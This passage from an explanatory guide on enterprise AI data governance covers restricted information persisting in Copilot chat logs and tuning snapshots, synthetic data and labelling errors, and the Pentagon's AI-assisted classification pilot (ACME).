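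Search indexes and caches need the same protection as the files, and so do chat logs, which are easier to overlook. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Copilot keeps a history of prompts, answers and citations that administrators can search. An administrator could therefore read an answer about Voss's warning without being allowed to open the letter. The engineer who left Project X may still have months of answers about it in old conversations, and the company has to decide whether to hide them.

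The training files are another copy. itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* reproduces a Microsoft notice that Copilot Tuning makes a snapshot of the selected documents. The service keeps this snapshot while the tuned agent is active, and rules against data loss that apply to the originals don't apply to it. A company that erased Voss's letter from its shared folders would also have to check the snapshot.

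Synthetic data, meaning text a model writes for training, can carry restricted information into an open model. Suppose the personnel model writes 5,000 sample warning letters and the company adds them to the general bucket. Some might repeat Voss's letter, and together they would probably show that absence is the most common reason for a warning. The samples should stay in the personnel bucket, as should any smaller model the company trains to imitate the personnel model. A few templates a personnel manager has read and approved could safely go to everyone.

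### When the labels are wrong

All of these rules assume that each document has the right permissions. The US Defense Department plans to use AI to help assign security classifications to its documents. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo ordering a small trial within six months. The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools the Air Force developed. If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially authorised officials have made until now. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the system's introduction in late November.

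An Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in the existing process. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help but could also misclassify information faster. He added that an adversary might piece together a secret from several declassified documents, and he questioned the short timetable.

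If a labelling tool marks a restricted file as general, the file trains parameters that everyone uses. The opposite error is less serious, because leaving a harmless file out of the general model's training data makes the model only slightly less useful. The tool should therefore restrict doubtful files until a person has reviewed them.

Spot checks can miss misplaced documents. If the company checks 300 of its 10,000 general documents at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 misplaced files. The company would do better to search the general bucket for documents that resemble personnel files or mention Project X, and have authorised staff check those first. It could also leave out anything close to a restricted subject, but that would remove useful material too. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model's training data, their stricter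 filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their own method, which directs what the model learns about a subject into parameters that can be removed, gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge.

The labelling tool also needs access control, because it has to read all 17,000 documents to sort them. If the company trains it on past decisions about restricted files, the full-access rule applies to it too, and only the three executives could query it directly. It could still label files for the whole company as a closed service that staff couldn't query, but the labels can also reveal information. An employee who could submit draft sentences and see which ones it marked as restricted might learn that a factory closure was a sensitive subject.
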